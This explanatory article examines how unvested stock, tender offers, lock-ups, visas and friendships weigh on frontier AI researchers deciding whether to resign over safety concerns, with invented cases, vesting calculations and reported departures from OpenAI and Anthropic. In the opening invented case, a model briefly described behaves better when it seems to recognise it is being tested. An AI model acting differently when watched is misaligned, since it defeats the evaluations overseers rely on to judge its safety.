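# How equity, pay, visas and friendships weigh on AI researchers deciding whether to quit

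## What a researcher gives up by resigning, and when that distorts judgment

Some researchers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, doubt that the work is safe and have to decide whether to keep doing it. Resigning usually means losing company stock. For a foreign researcher it can also mean losing the right to stay in the country, and for many it means no longer working beside close friends. What a researcher gives up is everything they lose by resigning on a given date instead of staying. Some of these losses are good reasons to stay, but some lead people to act against their own judgment or change the judgment itself.

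An invented case illustrates the difference. Pilar, a Spanish safety researcher in San Francisco, has spent two years testing one company's models before release. The newest model behaves better when it seems to recognise that it is being tested. Pilar thinks there is a one in five chance that releasing it on the current schedule will lead to serious harm. When she took the job, she told herself she would resign if that chance ever passed one in ten. She will receive $6 million in stock only if she stays another two years. Her visa depends on her employer, and three of her closest friends are on her team.

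### How these companies pay

Salary and bonus are paid in cash. The rest of the pay is equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares, and its value follows the share price. Equity comes in two main forms.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which is normally the share's value on the day of the grant. An employee with an exercise price of $3 can buy a share for $3 even when it trades at $83. If the shares fall below $3, an option that had to be used that day would be worth nothing. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. Young companies tend to grant options and switch to RSUs as the share price rises, because the right to buy at an already high price is less attractive.

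Employees come to own a grant of either kind in instalments, a process called vesting, and they normally lose whatever has not vested when they resign. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years. Many begin with a cliff, an initial period (often a year) during which nothing vests, so someone with a one-year cliff who leaves after eleven months gets no stock. Many employers also make new grants to existing staff, so a researcher who has been there for years may still have a lot of unvested stock.

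Vested shares can be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no public market, so staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors at a set price. After a company lists on the stock market, a lock-up usually bars insiders from selling for a period. Some companies end the lock-up in stages. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that Anthropic's staff, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

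Suppose Pilar also has $4 million in vested shares. She keeps them if she resigns, so they don't add to the cost of leaving. But they give her a financial stake in the company until she sells them, even after she has left. If she resigns and warns the public about the company before selling, she may reduce the value of her own savings.

### Three ways the cost can act on the decision

Suppose that Pilar stays. She could have arrived there by quite different routes.

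In one version, Pilar still puts the chance of serious harm at one in five but decides that staying is right. If she resigned, she would probably have to leave the United States. Her parents live partly on her income, and her successor on the testing team might well be less willing to object to a release. She had considered none of this when she set one in ten as the risk at which she would resign, and she now knowingly raises that limit. Her reasons are legitimate. Few moral views require a person to accept any loss, however large, to reduce a large danger slightly, and one resignation may have only a small effect. The money is harder to judge than the visa or her parents' needs. Six million dollars matters a great deal to someone with debts and dependants, and rather less to someone who already has twenty million. Ethicists disagree about how much weight a private gain deserves against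 a risk to other people, and facts about vesting don't settle the question. The money is a legitimate reason for Pilar because she knows how much weight she is giving it and would defend that weight to someone with nothing to gain.

Pilar might weigh the visa, her parents and the money, conclude that she should resign anyway, but stay. She first puts off leaving until her equity vests in February, then until the company pays bonuses in March. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against your own judgment about what is best. Her view of the model has not changed, though. She can still write up the test results accurately and vote against the release, even if she argues less forcefully than she would with nothing to lose.

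In the last version, Pilar's estimate drifts over the spring from one in five to one in twenty, though nobody has run a new test. She has come to find the reassuring arguments more convincing, such as that the odd behaviour might come from the way her team built the test, or that a later stage of training might remove it. She checks the alarming papers line by line for errors and skims the comforting ones. One in twenty is below her threshold for resigning, so by her own rule she no longer has a reason to leave, and she feels no conflict about staying. Psychologists use the term self-serving bias for the tendency to find a conclusion more convincing when it benefits oneself, usually without noticing.

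This is the worst of the three for other people, because Pilar's job is to tell them how dangerous the model is. If she stays against her own judgment, they can still get her undistorted estimate. But if her own interests have shifted the estimate, she reports one in twenty in good faith, and colleagues who trust her lower their own figures. She has a conflict of interest even though she is honest, because her private gain depends on a judgment that is supposed to be impartial.

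Pilar can reasonably consider what she would lose by leaving when she decides what to do, but it should not affect her prediction of what the model will do, because her grant is the same size whether or not the model is safe. If her three friends have studied the same tests and are not worried, she should treat that as some evidence about the model. Her wish to keep having lunch with them is not evidence, but she will feel it in the same conversation in which she hears their views, and she may not be able to tell afterwards which influenced her.

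An outsider cannot easily tell the three versions apart, because Pilar stays in her job in all of them. Even Pilar would find the last hard to detect, because a distorted belief feels much like being reassured after reconsidering the evidence, and lowering her estimate from one in five to one in twenty may simply be correct. The money can also affect her in more than one way over time. It may first keep her from resigning when she believes she should. That is uncomfortable, and lowering her estimate would end the discomfort just as resigning would.

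The companies have some interest in the problem too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. At the time of the report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was said to worry that AI workers put money ahead of the mission. The question is easier for a candidate who has only imagined the fortune than for someone in Pilar's position, who may already have told her parents about it.

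### Pressure to leave

Pressure can also push a researcher to leave, so resigning isn't necessarily the more honest choice. Pilar would feel this pressure if two of her three friends had already resigned in protest and now spoke of those who remain as accomplices, and if a rival company offered her a grant larger than the one she would forfeit. She might also be exhausted, and have noticed that people who resign over safety get invitations and admiring profiles that people who stay and fix things mostly don't.

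Any of these, certainly exhaustion, can be a fair reason to resign. They can also push a researcher out against her own judgment, if she thinks she would do more good inside but leaves because she cannot face her friends. They can distort her estimate too. If she already wants to leave, she may find that it has risen from one in five to one in three, again without a new test, and she can then describe a career move as a matter of conscience. Her unvested stock may even help in that case by giving her a reason to stay, though the two pressures would cancel out only by luck.

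### How much money is involved

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Fore estimated the combined wealth of Anthropic's employees at that price to be $232 billion. Divided among about 5,300 people, that is a mean of roughly $44 million.

The arithmetic is right, but "wealth" is an imprecise word for what the total contains. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reached the same total from two counts in the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. These are the number of shares that people could still buy with options and the number promised through RSUs.

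| Kind of equity | Shares | Value at $83 | Mean per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion | $27.8 million |
| RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion | $16.1 million |
| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |

More than a third of the total was unvested stock. According to EconoTimes, the RSUs had not met their service condition on the day of the listing, so their holders had to keep working to receive the shares. Staff who resigned that day would have lost an average of about $16 million each, or more if some of the options were also unvested.

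The total also excludes shares that employees already owned outright, so it understates their wealth in that respect. Other factors make it too high. Exercising all the options would cost their holders about $5.2 billion, at an average exercise price of $2.91, or just under $1 million per employee, and they would owe much more than that in tax. Some of the options may also belong to former employees, who are not among the 5,300.

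The founders' main holdings seem to be outside the pool of options and RSUs. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, described the $44 million as the average for staff other than founders, and put the combined holdings of employees and the seven founders at about $433 billion, at a share price of $97.17. The options and RSUs are worth $272 billion at that price, which leaves $161 billion, or $23 billion per founder. That fits the published estimates of the founders' fortunes. But the founders also have stock options, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, and the pool may include them. If it does, the mean for everyone else is somewhat below $44 million.

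A bigger problem with the mean is that few employees are close to it. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited estimates by Hill, a private-markets investment firm, that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the staff, the median employee would have about $10 million or less, which is under a quarter of the mean. These figures come from a model, not payroll records, and another count that Fore cited puts only "at least 400" people above $100 million. But people who joined early, when the exercise price was very low, clearly pull the average far above what a typical researcher has.

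All these values move with the share price. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and $88.30 on its second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The mean holding of options and RSUs therefore fell from about $51 million to about $47 million in one day. Few people with that much at stake could be indifferent to news about their employer.

The best available figure for OpenAI is its stock-based pay, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Salaries for many roles start above $200,000 on top of that. The $1.5 million is one year's pay, whereas Anthropic's $44 million is a holding that built up over several years while the share price rose sharply, so comparing the two doesn't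 show which company is more generous. Anthropic's spending on staff is a closer comparison. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put it at more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That is too much to be salary alone, so it presumably includes stock.

Sums of this size do not always deter people from resigning. For example, two Anthropic researchers might each have $10 million. One joined early, her options have vested, and she has sold enough to live on for the rest of her life. Resigning would cost her a salary she no longer needs and any new grants she would have received. The other joined in 2025 and has almost nothing but RSUs, so he would lose nearly all of his $10 million if he resigned this month.

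## Calculating the cost of leaving on a given date

A researcher can estimate the cost of leaving from the grant agreements, a recent payslip and the terms of the next job.

1. List every grant: how many shares or units have not vested, when each instalment vests, and the exercise price if the grant is an option.
2. Multiply the unvested shares by today's share price. For an option, use the share price minus the exercise price.
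3. Add the salary and bonuses that staying would bring over the same period, and take off tax.
4. Subtract what the next job would pay over that period, also after tax.
5. Do the sum again for a departure three months later, and compare the two results.

The calculation should cover the time the researcher would otherwise have stayed. Someone who was going to leave next autumn anyway to move to Lisbon shouldn't count stock that vests after that.

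The cost of leaving excludes vested shares, unless the contract lets the company cancel them. It includes any vested options the researcher would lose by leaving. Many companies give leavers about 90 days to exercise vested options, and a leaver who can't raise the money for the exercise price and the tax in that time loses them.

### A worked example

Hamid, an invented researcher, joined Anthropic in September 2025, when a funding round valued the company at $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). He received RSUs worth $2 million that vest evenly over 48 months, and he has had no other grant. A real researcher would need to take the schedule from their own grant agreement, because terms can differ even between colleagues.

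When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its reported valuation was $1.5 trillion, about 8.2 times as high. Hamid's grant has not grown quite as much, because Anthropic has issued new shares since he joined and each old share is now a smaller fraction of the company (dilution). If dilution came to 15%, his grant is worth about $14 million.

The 15% dilution figure is probably a little low. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and it reported selling almost $118 billion of new shares at the listing, including a private sale to seven technology companies. Those two share sales alone diluted earlier holders by about 14%, and they followed another funding round in February. With 21% dilution, the grant would be worth $13 million.

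Hamid can avoid this problem by counting units. A grant worth $14 million at $83 a share is about 168,000 units, which he can multiply by the current price. He also doesn't need to work out what a headline valuation includes. MarketWatch counted about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, worth only $1.1 trillion at $83 each, so the $1.5 trillion figure seems to include shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. He doesn't need to value the Class E shares that Anthropic set aside for employees, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because they carry a vote on a few matters but no economic rights.

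By November 2026 Hamid has worked for 14 months. About $4.1 million of the grant has vested and $9.9 million has not. About $290,000 more vests with each further month of work.

Tax takes a large part of this. RSUs count as ordinary income when the company delivers the shares. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), a company can cover the tax when it goes public either by withholding some of the employee's shares and paying the tax in cash, or by selling some of the shares on the market. Either way, a researcher in California with an income like Hamid's keeps roughly half.

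What he loses also depends on where he goes. Suppose his salary is $400,000. A rival company would pay the same salary plus $1.5 million a year in stock, which was OpenAI's average in 2025. A nonprofit research group would pay $200,000 and no stock. Suppose also that tax takes half of his income at either company and a third at the nonprofit, and that share prices stay where they are. These are the totals for the 34 months that his grant still has to run:

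| | Stay at Anthropic | Join a rival | Join a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | $9.9 million | $4.3 million | none |
| Salary | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Total after tax | $5.5 million | $2.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of leaving now | | $2.8 million | $5.1 million |
| Cost of leaving in three months | | $2.6 million | $4.7 million |

The $9.9 million that Hamid might quote to a friend is nearly twice what leaving for the nonprofit would cost him, and more than three times what joining the rival would. Most of the difference is tax. If he expected to stay only one more year anyway, just $3.5 million of the stock, before tax, would count toward the cost of leaving now.

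The result is also less stable than it looks in the table. Hamid's unvested stock lost about $1 million between the close of Anthropic's first day of trading and the close of its second, more than he earns from three months of vesting. That lowered his cost of leaving, even though the safety of the company's models had not changed.

### Why old grants hold people harder

Hamid's grant was for a fixed number of units, so its dollar value has risen with their price. It added $500,000 a year to his salary when he joined and now adds $3.5 million a year for the same work. A new employer would normally set his grant in dollars at today's price, based on what it thinks his work is worth, and so would Anthropic if it were hiring him now. If he left, his pay would go back to the market rate. The faster the company has grown since a researcher joined, the wider the gap between their pay and the market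 rate, and it can be widest for someone whose job hasn't changed.

A rising share price can also make leaving easier. It has made Hamid's vested shares worth $4.1 million, or about $2 million after tax, which is enough to live on for quite a while without a job. Whether he feels freer or more tied to the company probably depends on how much he already has and what he plans to do with the rest. For someone who joined six months ago and has little vested, the rise has mostly increased what they would give up by leaving.

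With even vesting, the three-month comparison gives the same result every quarter. In November, waiting until February is worth about $450,000 after tax to Hamid if he is going to the nonprofit. In February, waiting until May will be worth the same again. If that is enough to keep him for one quarter, it is enough to keep him for every quarter until the grant runs out in September 2029. Unless he expects something else to change, "I'll go after the next vesting date" is a decision to stay for 34 months, though he may not realize it.

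Waiting for a cliff is different. If Hamid's grant had a one-year cliff, $3.5 million would have vested on a single day, and in his eleventh month he would have gained as much by waiting a few weeks as by working the whole following year. A researcher can reasonably wait for a date like that and then leave. It is also reasonable to wait for an annual bonus that is due in a month, as long as the researcher doesn't then stay for the next one.

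In practice, stock vests in lumps of various sizes. Cooley advises companies to consider setting vesting dates inside the periods when staff may trade, to make it easier to sell shares to cover the tax. Listed companies usually open those periods after they publish quarterly results. If Hamid's stock vested quarterly, he would receive about $870,000 on each date, and leaving the day before would cost him all of it.

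A researcher who keeps receiving new stock grants can't bring the cost of leaving down to zero by waiting. Suppose a company gives her $2 million in stock every year, each grant vests over four years, and the share price never moves. After four years, she will always have between $3 million and $5 million unvested.

### Rival offers and retention bonuses

The rival in Hamid's table pays an average grant. A company that badly wants him could offer to replace everything he would forfeit, so that joining it would cost him nothing. Joining the nonprofit would still cost him $5.1 million.

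A new employer can offer far more than the value of the stock a researcher gives up by leaving. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta, a competitor, had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that only a small number of leadership roles attracted offers that large. But even $10 million would have covered Hamid's unvested stock.

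OpenAI responded in August 2025 with special awards for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, paid in instalments over two years. Researchers receive a retention bonus like this only if they are still employed on a certain date, so it counts in the calculation the same way as unvested stock. Some employers pay the bonus first and demand it back from anyone who leaves early. The calculation is much the same, though a researcher who has already spent the money on a house may find it harder to leave.

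OpenAI was trying to stop people from joining competitors, but the awards raised the cost of leaving for every recipient, including those who wanted to join a university or a nonprofit. Meta's offers did nothing to lower that cost for them. A bidding war makes it cheap to move between frontier AI companies but expensive to leave them altogether. That may suit a researcher who thinks one company is careless and another is not. It doesn't help someone who thinks nobody should be building these models yet, though the money might change his mind.

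### Shares that a leaver keeps

If Hamid resigns, he keeps his $4.1 million in vested shares, so he still loses money if the share price falls. If the price halved, he would lose about $7 million before tax while employed, but about $2 million the day after resigning. Resigning therefore removes about 70% of his exposure to the share price at once, and he can remove the rest only by selling his shares.

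A lock-up delays the sale. It takes nothing from a leaver, provided that former staff may sell on the same dates as current staff, so it is a poor reason to stay. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and MarketWatch took the dates and maximum amounts from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
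| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | about 1.7 billion |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later set of results, over the next year | the remainder |

The first release covered current and former directors, officers, employees and consultants, but not founders, so Hamid would still have been included if he had resigned the week before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) described a cap of 10% of that group's locked-up holdings.

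The four dates from December to February seem to apply mainly to other shareholders, because Fore said staff could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the 2026 results. If those percentages apply to his vested shares, Hamid could have sold about $400,000 on the first day and could sell a further $1.4 million in early 2027. More than half would stay locked for longer. The lock-up would not stop him from criticising Anthropic in public while he owned a large block of its stock.

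The price may well fall before he can sell. MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer expected the shares to drift lower as more came up for sale. But the schedule was public before trading began, so buyers could already have allowed for it in the price they paid. Employees at Cerebras, which makes AI chips, lost money by holding on to their stock. Its shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

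Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares. He could not sell them until the company went public and its lock-up ended. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. The shares were a large part of his wealth, and he was "sort of stressing" about them.

Ho left to start a company that would sell training data to AI developers, not over safety. He thought cheap competitors were forcing the leading companies to spend more and more for a temporary advantage. But like a safety researcher with a warning to give, he believed something about his former employer that would hurt his own savings if investors came to agree. He still wrote publicly that the frontier companies were overvalued, and that a 50% fall after OpenAI's listing was plausible but a doubling was not. A 50% fall would have cost him about $350,000. One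 case can't show how often people speak against their own holdings, and Ho had far less at stake than many who joined earlier.

### Tender offers

Ho advised his former colleagues to sell in a tender offer if they were eligible. Anthropic arranged one in February 2026 for current and former employees, at a valuation of about $350 billion. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, cited a Bloomberg report that the sale could total $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many eligible people took part. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), new investors were discussing the same valuation for the funding round then under way, so staff did not have to accept a discount to sell.

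They did give up later gains. Even after dilution, a share sold in February was worth more than three times as much at the listing price nine months later. An Anthropic researcher who had followed advice like Ho's that winter would have missed out on a great deal of money. She would also have spent those nine months with less money depending on the company's success, which has some value for someone whose job is to judge whether its models are safe.

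OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was similar in size. Current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, although the company had authorised up to $10.3 billion. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so Ho would not have qualified whether he stayed or left.

A tender offer can add to the cost of leaving if former staff can't sell on the same terms as current staff. If they can sell as much, at the same price and on the same day, a researcher has no reason to wait for the next sale before quitting. According to CNBC, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each in its tender offers but former employees only $2 million, until it promised equal limits in June 2024. Someone with $10 million in vested shares who resigned before one of those offers kept the shares but couldn't sell $8 million of them in that offer.

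## Researchers who gave up or risked equity to leave or speak

Staff who resign normally keep their vested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose theirs unless they promised never to criticise the company. At least one researcher refused, putting most of his savings at risk. Others, at OpenAI and elsewhere, have given up stock that had not yet vested. Whether the shares had vested matters to the person leaving and to anyone deciding how far to trust what that person says afterwards.

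### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and at first said little about why. Other former staff had been just as quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, found an explanation in the company's exit agreement, which barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

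New employees had little warning of this. OpenAI paid them in units that carried a share of future profits, and the terms required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release usually just waives legal claims against the employer, so even someone who read the terms closely might not have worried. The release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the ban on criticism, the secrecy clause and a promise not to recruit former colleagues.

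In return, leavers kept what they had already earned. Contract law generally requires a party that adds new terms to offer something new for them, so a court might have refused to enforce the agreement. But a leaver could only find out by refusing to sign, risking the money and going to court.

Departing OpenAI employees also had little time to decide whether to sign. Five days after the first report, Vox published internal documents and emails showing that in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. Another representative warned a second departing employee that not signing "could impact your equity".

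One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying he could keep his units but not take part in any future tender offer, so he might have had to wait many years to turn them into cash. As Vox pointed out, this still let OpenAI truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Most departing employees gave in and signed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

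Vox then found Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's staff equity. The documents contained the 60-day rule, let OpenAI reduce a fired employee's vested equity to zero, and gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule in plain language.

The signature shows that Altman had the chance to know for more than a year, but it doesn't prove that he did, because chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further. In a court declaration that Fortune (2025) quoted, he said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. Markov's declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor,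 so he had an interest of his own.

OpenAI later dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork. It also released former staff from existing bans, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. People with these mutual agreements may still be unable to criticise OpenAI, and if their agreement has a secrecy clause, they can't tell anyone about the restriction.

When Vox also asked about tender offers, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that former staff had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". The spokesperson did not promise that they could sell the same amount, and OpenAI kept a lower cap on sales by former staff until the following month.

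### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. The following year he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He later said that Altman seemed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted, and he was prepared to lose all of it. TIME put its value at about $2 million. He had earlier written in an online discussion that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If that and the $1.7 million figure are both right, losing the equity would have left the family with at most about $300,000.

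He took this risk because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, he wrote, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Media attention scared him a bit, and he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

One participant in the discussion asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought this very unlikely, arguing that he had a decent chance of being offered a senior job in AI safety and that nobody who has promised not to criticise a leading AI company should hold one, especially in policy. A similar argument is that secret promises are especially harmful because other people may take the signer's silence for approval. These are good reasons to refuse for someone who expects to advise governments, but weaker ones for an engineer who plans to leave AI and never discuss it in public, even though the engineer would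 have had to give up just as much by refusing.

After refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He could give his opinion of the company but could not disclose its confidential information to support that opinion.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to New York Magazine, although Piper's first report said he had to surrender it. The magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 5 October 2026. The Chinese commentary account 不懂经 (2026) summarised the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* and warned against treating people who leave as saints who gave up everything. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025. If Kokotajlo held his equity until then, it was probably worth several times what he had been ready to lose, even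 after dilution.

His is the best-known sacrifice in the industry, but he kept the $1.7 million and lost only his salary and any unvested equity, as anyone who resigns would. His refusal was still brave, because he couldn't have known that OpenAI would back down within weeks. But his case is a poor guide to what refusing costs, because a researcher who refuses a similar agreement elsewhere might lose the money, especially if no journalist hears about it.

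### Leavers who signed, and one whom OpenAI fired

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, did sign. He later wrote that he had done so only to avoid losing his vested equity, and that OpenAI released him after the Vox reports. Before his release, an outsider could easily have mistaken his silence for satisfaction with the company. In June 2024, he and Kokotajlo signed an open letter calling for protection for AI whistleblowers.

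The secrecy clause made it hard to find out who had signed. In an online exchange, someone asked William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024, *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*. Former employees who had signed would break the agreement by admitting it, so the safest response for them was not to answer. Readers could guess that someone who stayed silent had signed, since anyone who hadn't could say so, but they couldn't be sure.

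OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking information. By his account, he had fallen out of favour for refusing to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and for writing a memo criticising OpenAI's security, which he shared with the board after a serious security incident. He also says the supposed leak contained nothing confidential. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

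Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, and offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit documents. He refused. Under the usual rules he would have lost that stock anyway, so OpenAI was in effect offering to buy his silence, as employers often do with severance pay. With Kokotajlo it was threatening to take back pay he had already earned, which is much more serious. But both men faced much the same choice. They could sign and have a large sum of money, or refuse and expect to go without it.

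### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any stock vests (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduced Coxon's resignation post, which accused both of his employers of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he had called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the race to force companies to cut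 corners, which is why he gave up his stock.

Nobody has published the size of his grant. Suppose it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years with the six-month cliff. If he had stayed two more months, $500,000 would have vested, so resigning when he did would have cost him that amount. He would have lost the other $3.5 million even if he had left two months later, because it was pay for years of work that he no longer wanted to do.

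That is still a lot of money for two months' work, but Coxon would have spent those months helping to build models he had come to fear. According to the summary by 不懂经, he made up his mind after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some people in the conversation no longer expected government regulation to come in time, let alone international cooperation.

He could probably afford to leave because he kept his equity in OpenAI, though its size is not public. Giving up the same Anthropic stock would have been much harder on a researcher with a $4 million grant, no savings and parents to support.

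### Other departures in 2025 and 2026

Several other researchers have resigned with public warnings, but reports rarely mention what happened to their equity. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the race towards human-level AI a very risky gamble (Nolan, 2025). In February 2026 the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team left, warning that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). At about the same time, a researcher leaving OpenAI warned that its technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understood well enough to prevent.

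David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 after three and a half years. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson had been responsible for the safety reports on 12 major model releases. He thought he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes.

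Mills wrote that people who left earlier, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had "presumably" left after their stock vested. This is probably true of their original grants but not of newer ones, so Robinson may well have forfeited more than Coxon did. Coxon's loss is better known partly because he talked about it and it's easy to explain.

Researchers who leave lose more than money. Kokotajlo recalled that after he left, another researcher told him he was nothing now and had nobody to protect him. They also lose access to computing power, colleagues and early knowledge of what the next models can do. Coxon said that staying at a lab can be a way of coping with helplessness, since watching the next model train at least feels like taking part. For a researcher who already has $10 million, these losses may matter more than another $2 million in stock.

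Staff who speak up without resigning can also lose stock. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say OpenAI fired them on pretexts at the start of October 2026 to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Being fired normally stops vesting, just as resigning does, so a researcher with a large unvested grant may object more quietly after reading about the dispute.

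### What giving up stock is evidence of

| | Unvested stock | Vested stock |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | lost whatever had not vested | risked about $1.7 million and kept it |
| Hilton | lost whatever had not vested | kept it by signing |
| Aschenbrenner | refused close to $1 million offered for signing | none |
| Coxon | lost his whole Anthropic grant | none at Anthropic, but kept his OpenAI equity |
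| Ho | lost whatever had not vested | kept about $700,000 that he could not yet sell |

Coxon would have lost his Anthropic grant even if he had left silently, so giving it up is evidence that he badly wanted to stop doing the work, but weaker evidence of how much he wanted to speak. Kokotajlo could have resigned and kept his vested equity by signing an agreement not to disparage the company. He risked the equity only to remain free to criticise the company, so his refusal is better evidence of how much he valued that freedom.

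Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and his forfeit supports that claim. He had no Anthropic stock when he posted the warning, so he would not have profited if it had pushed up the company's share price. Sceptics sometimes dismiss talk of human extinction as marketing because they think a product powerful enough that it might end the world would attract investors.

He still had a stake in OpenAI, though, and it's hard to say which way it would bias him. He might gain if his warning made all AI companies look more powerful, but would probably lose if it led governments to slow them all down. He would also gain if it drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so the warning was a poor way to do that. Andrew Ho's position was simpler, because he stood to lose money if investors believed him.

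None of this shows that a warning is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model will be seriously dangerous, and that a sincere researcher would be twice as likely to resign with a warning if it were. If the listener is certain the researcher is sincere, the warning doubles the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:2, so the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to about 33%. If the listener thinks the warning is a stunt unconnected to the danger, the estimate should stay at 20%.

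Giving up stock can move a doubtful listener closer to 33% by making a stunt less likely. On these assumptions it can't move them past 33%, even if the researcher gives up $100 million. For that, the listener would need a reason to trust the researcher's judgment as well as their honesty, such as a good record of predictions or test results that others can check.

Sincere people who know the subject disagree widely. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The difference in wording between the two questions can't explain a gap that large. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that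 he believed his estimate, but hardly any evidence that 70% is closer to the truth than 5%.

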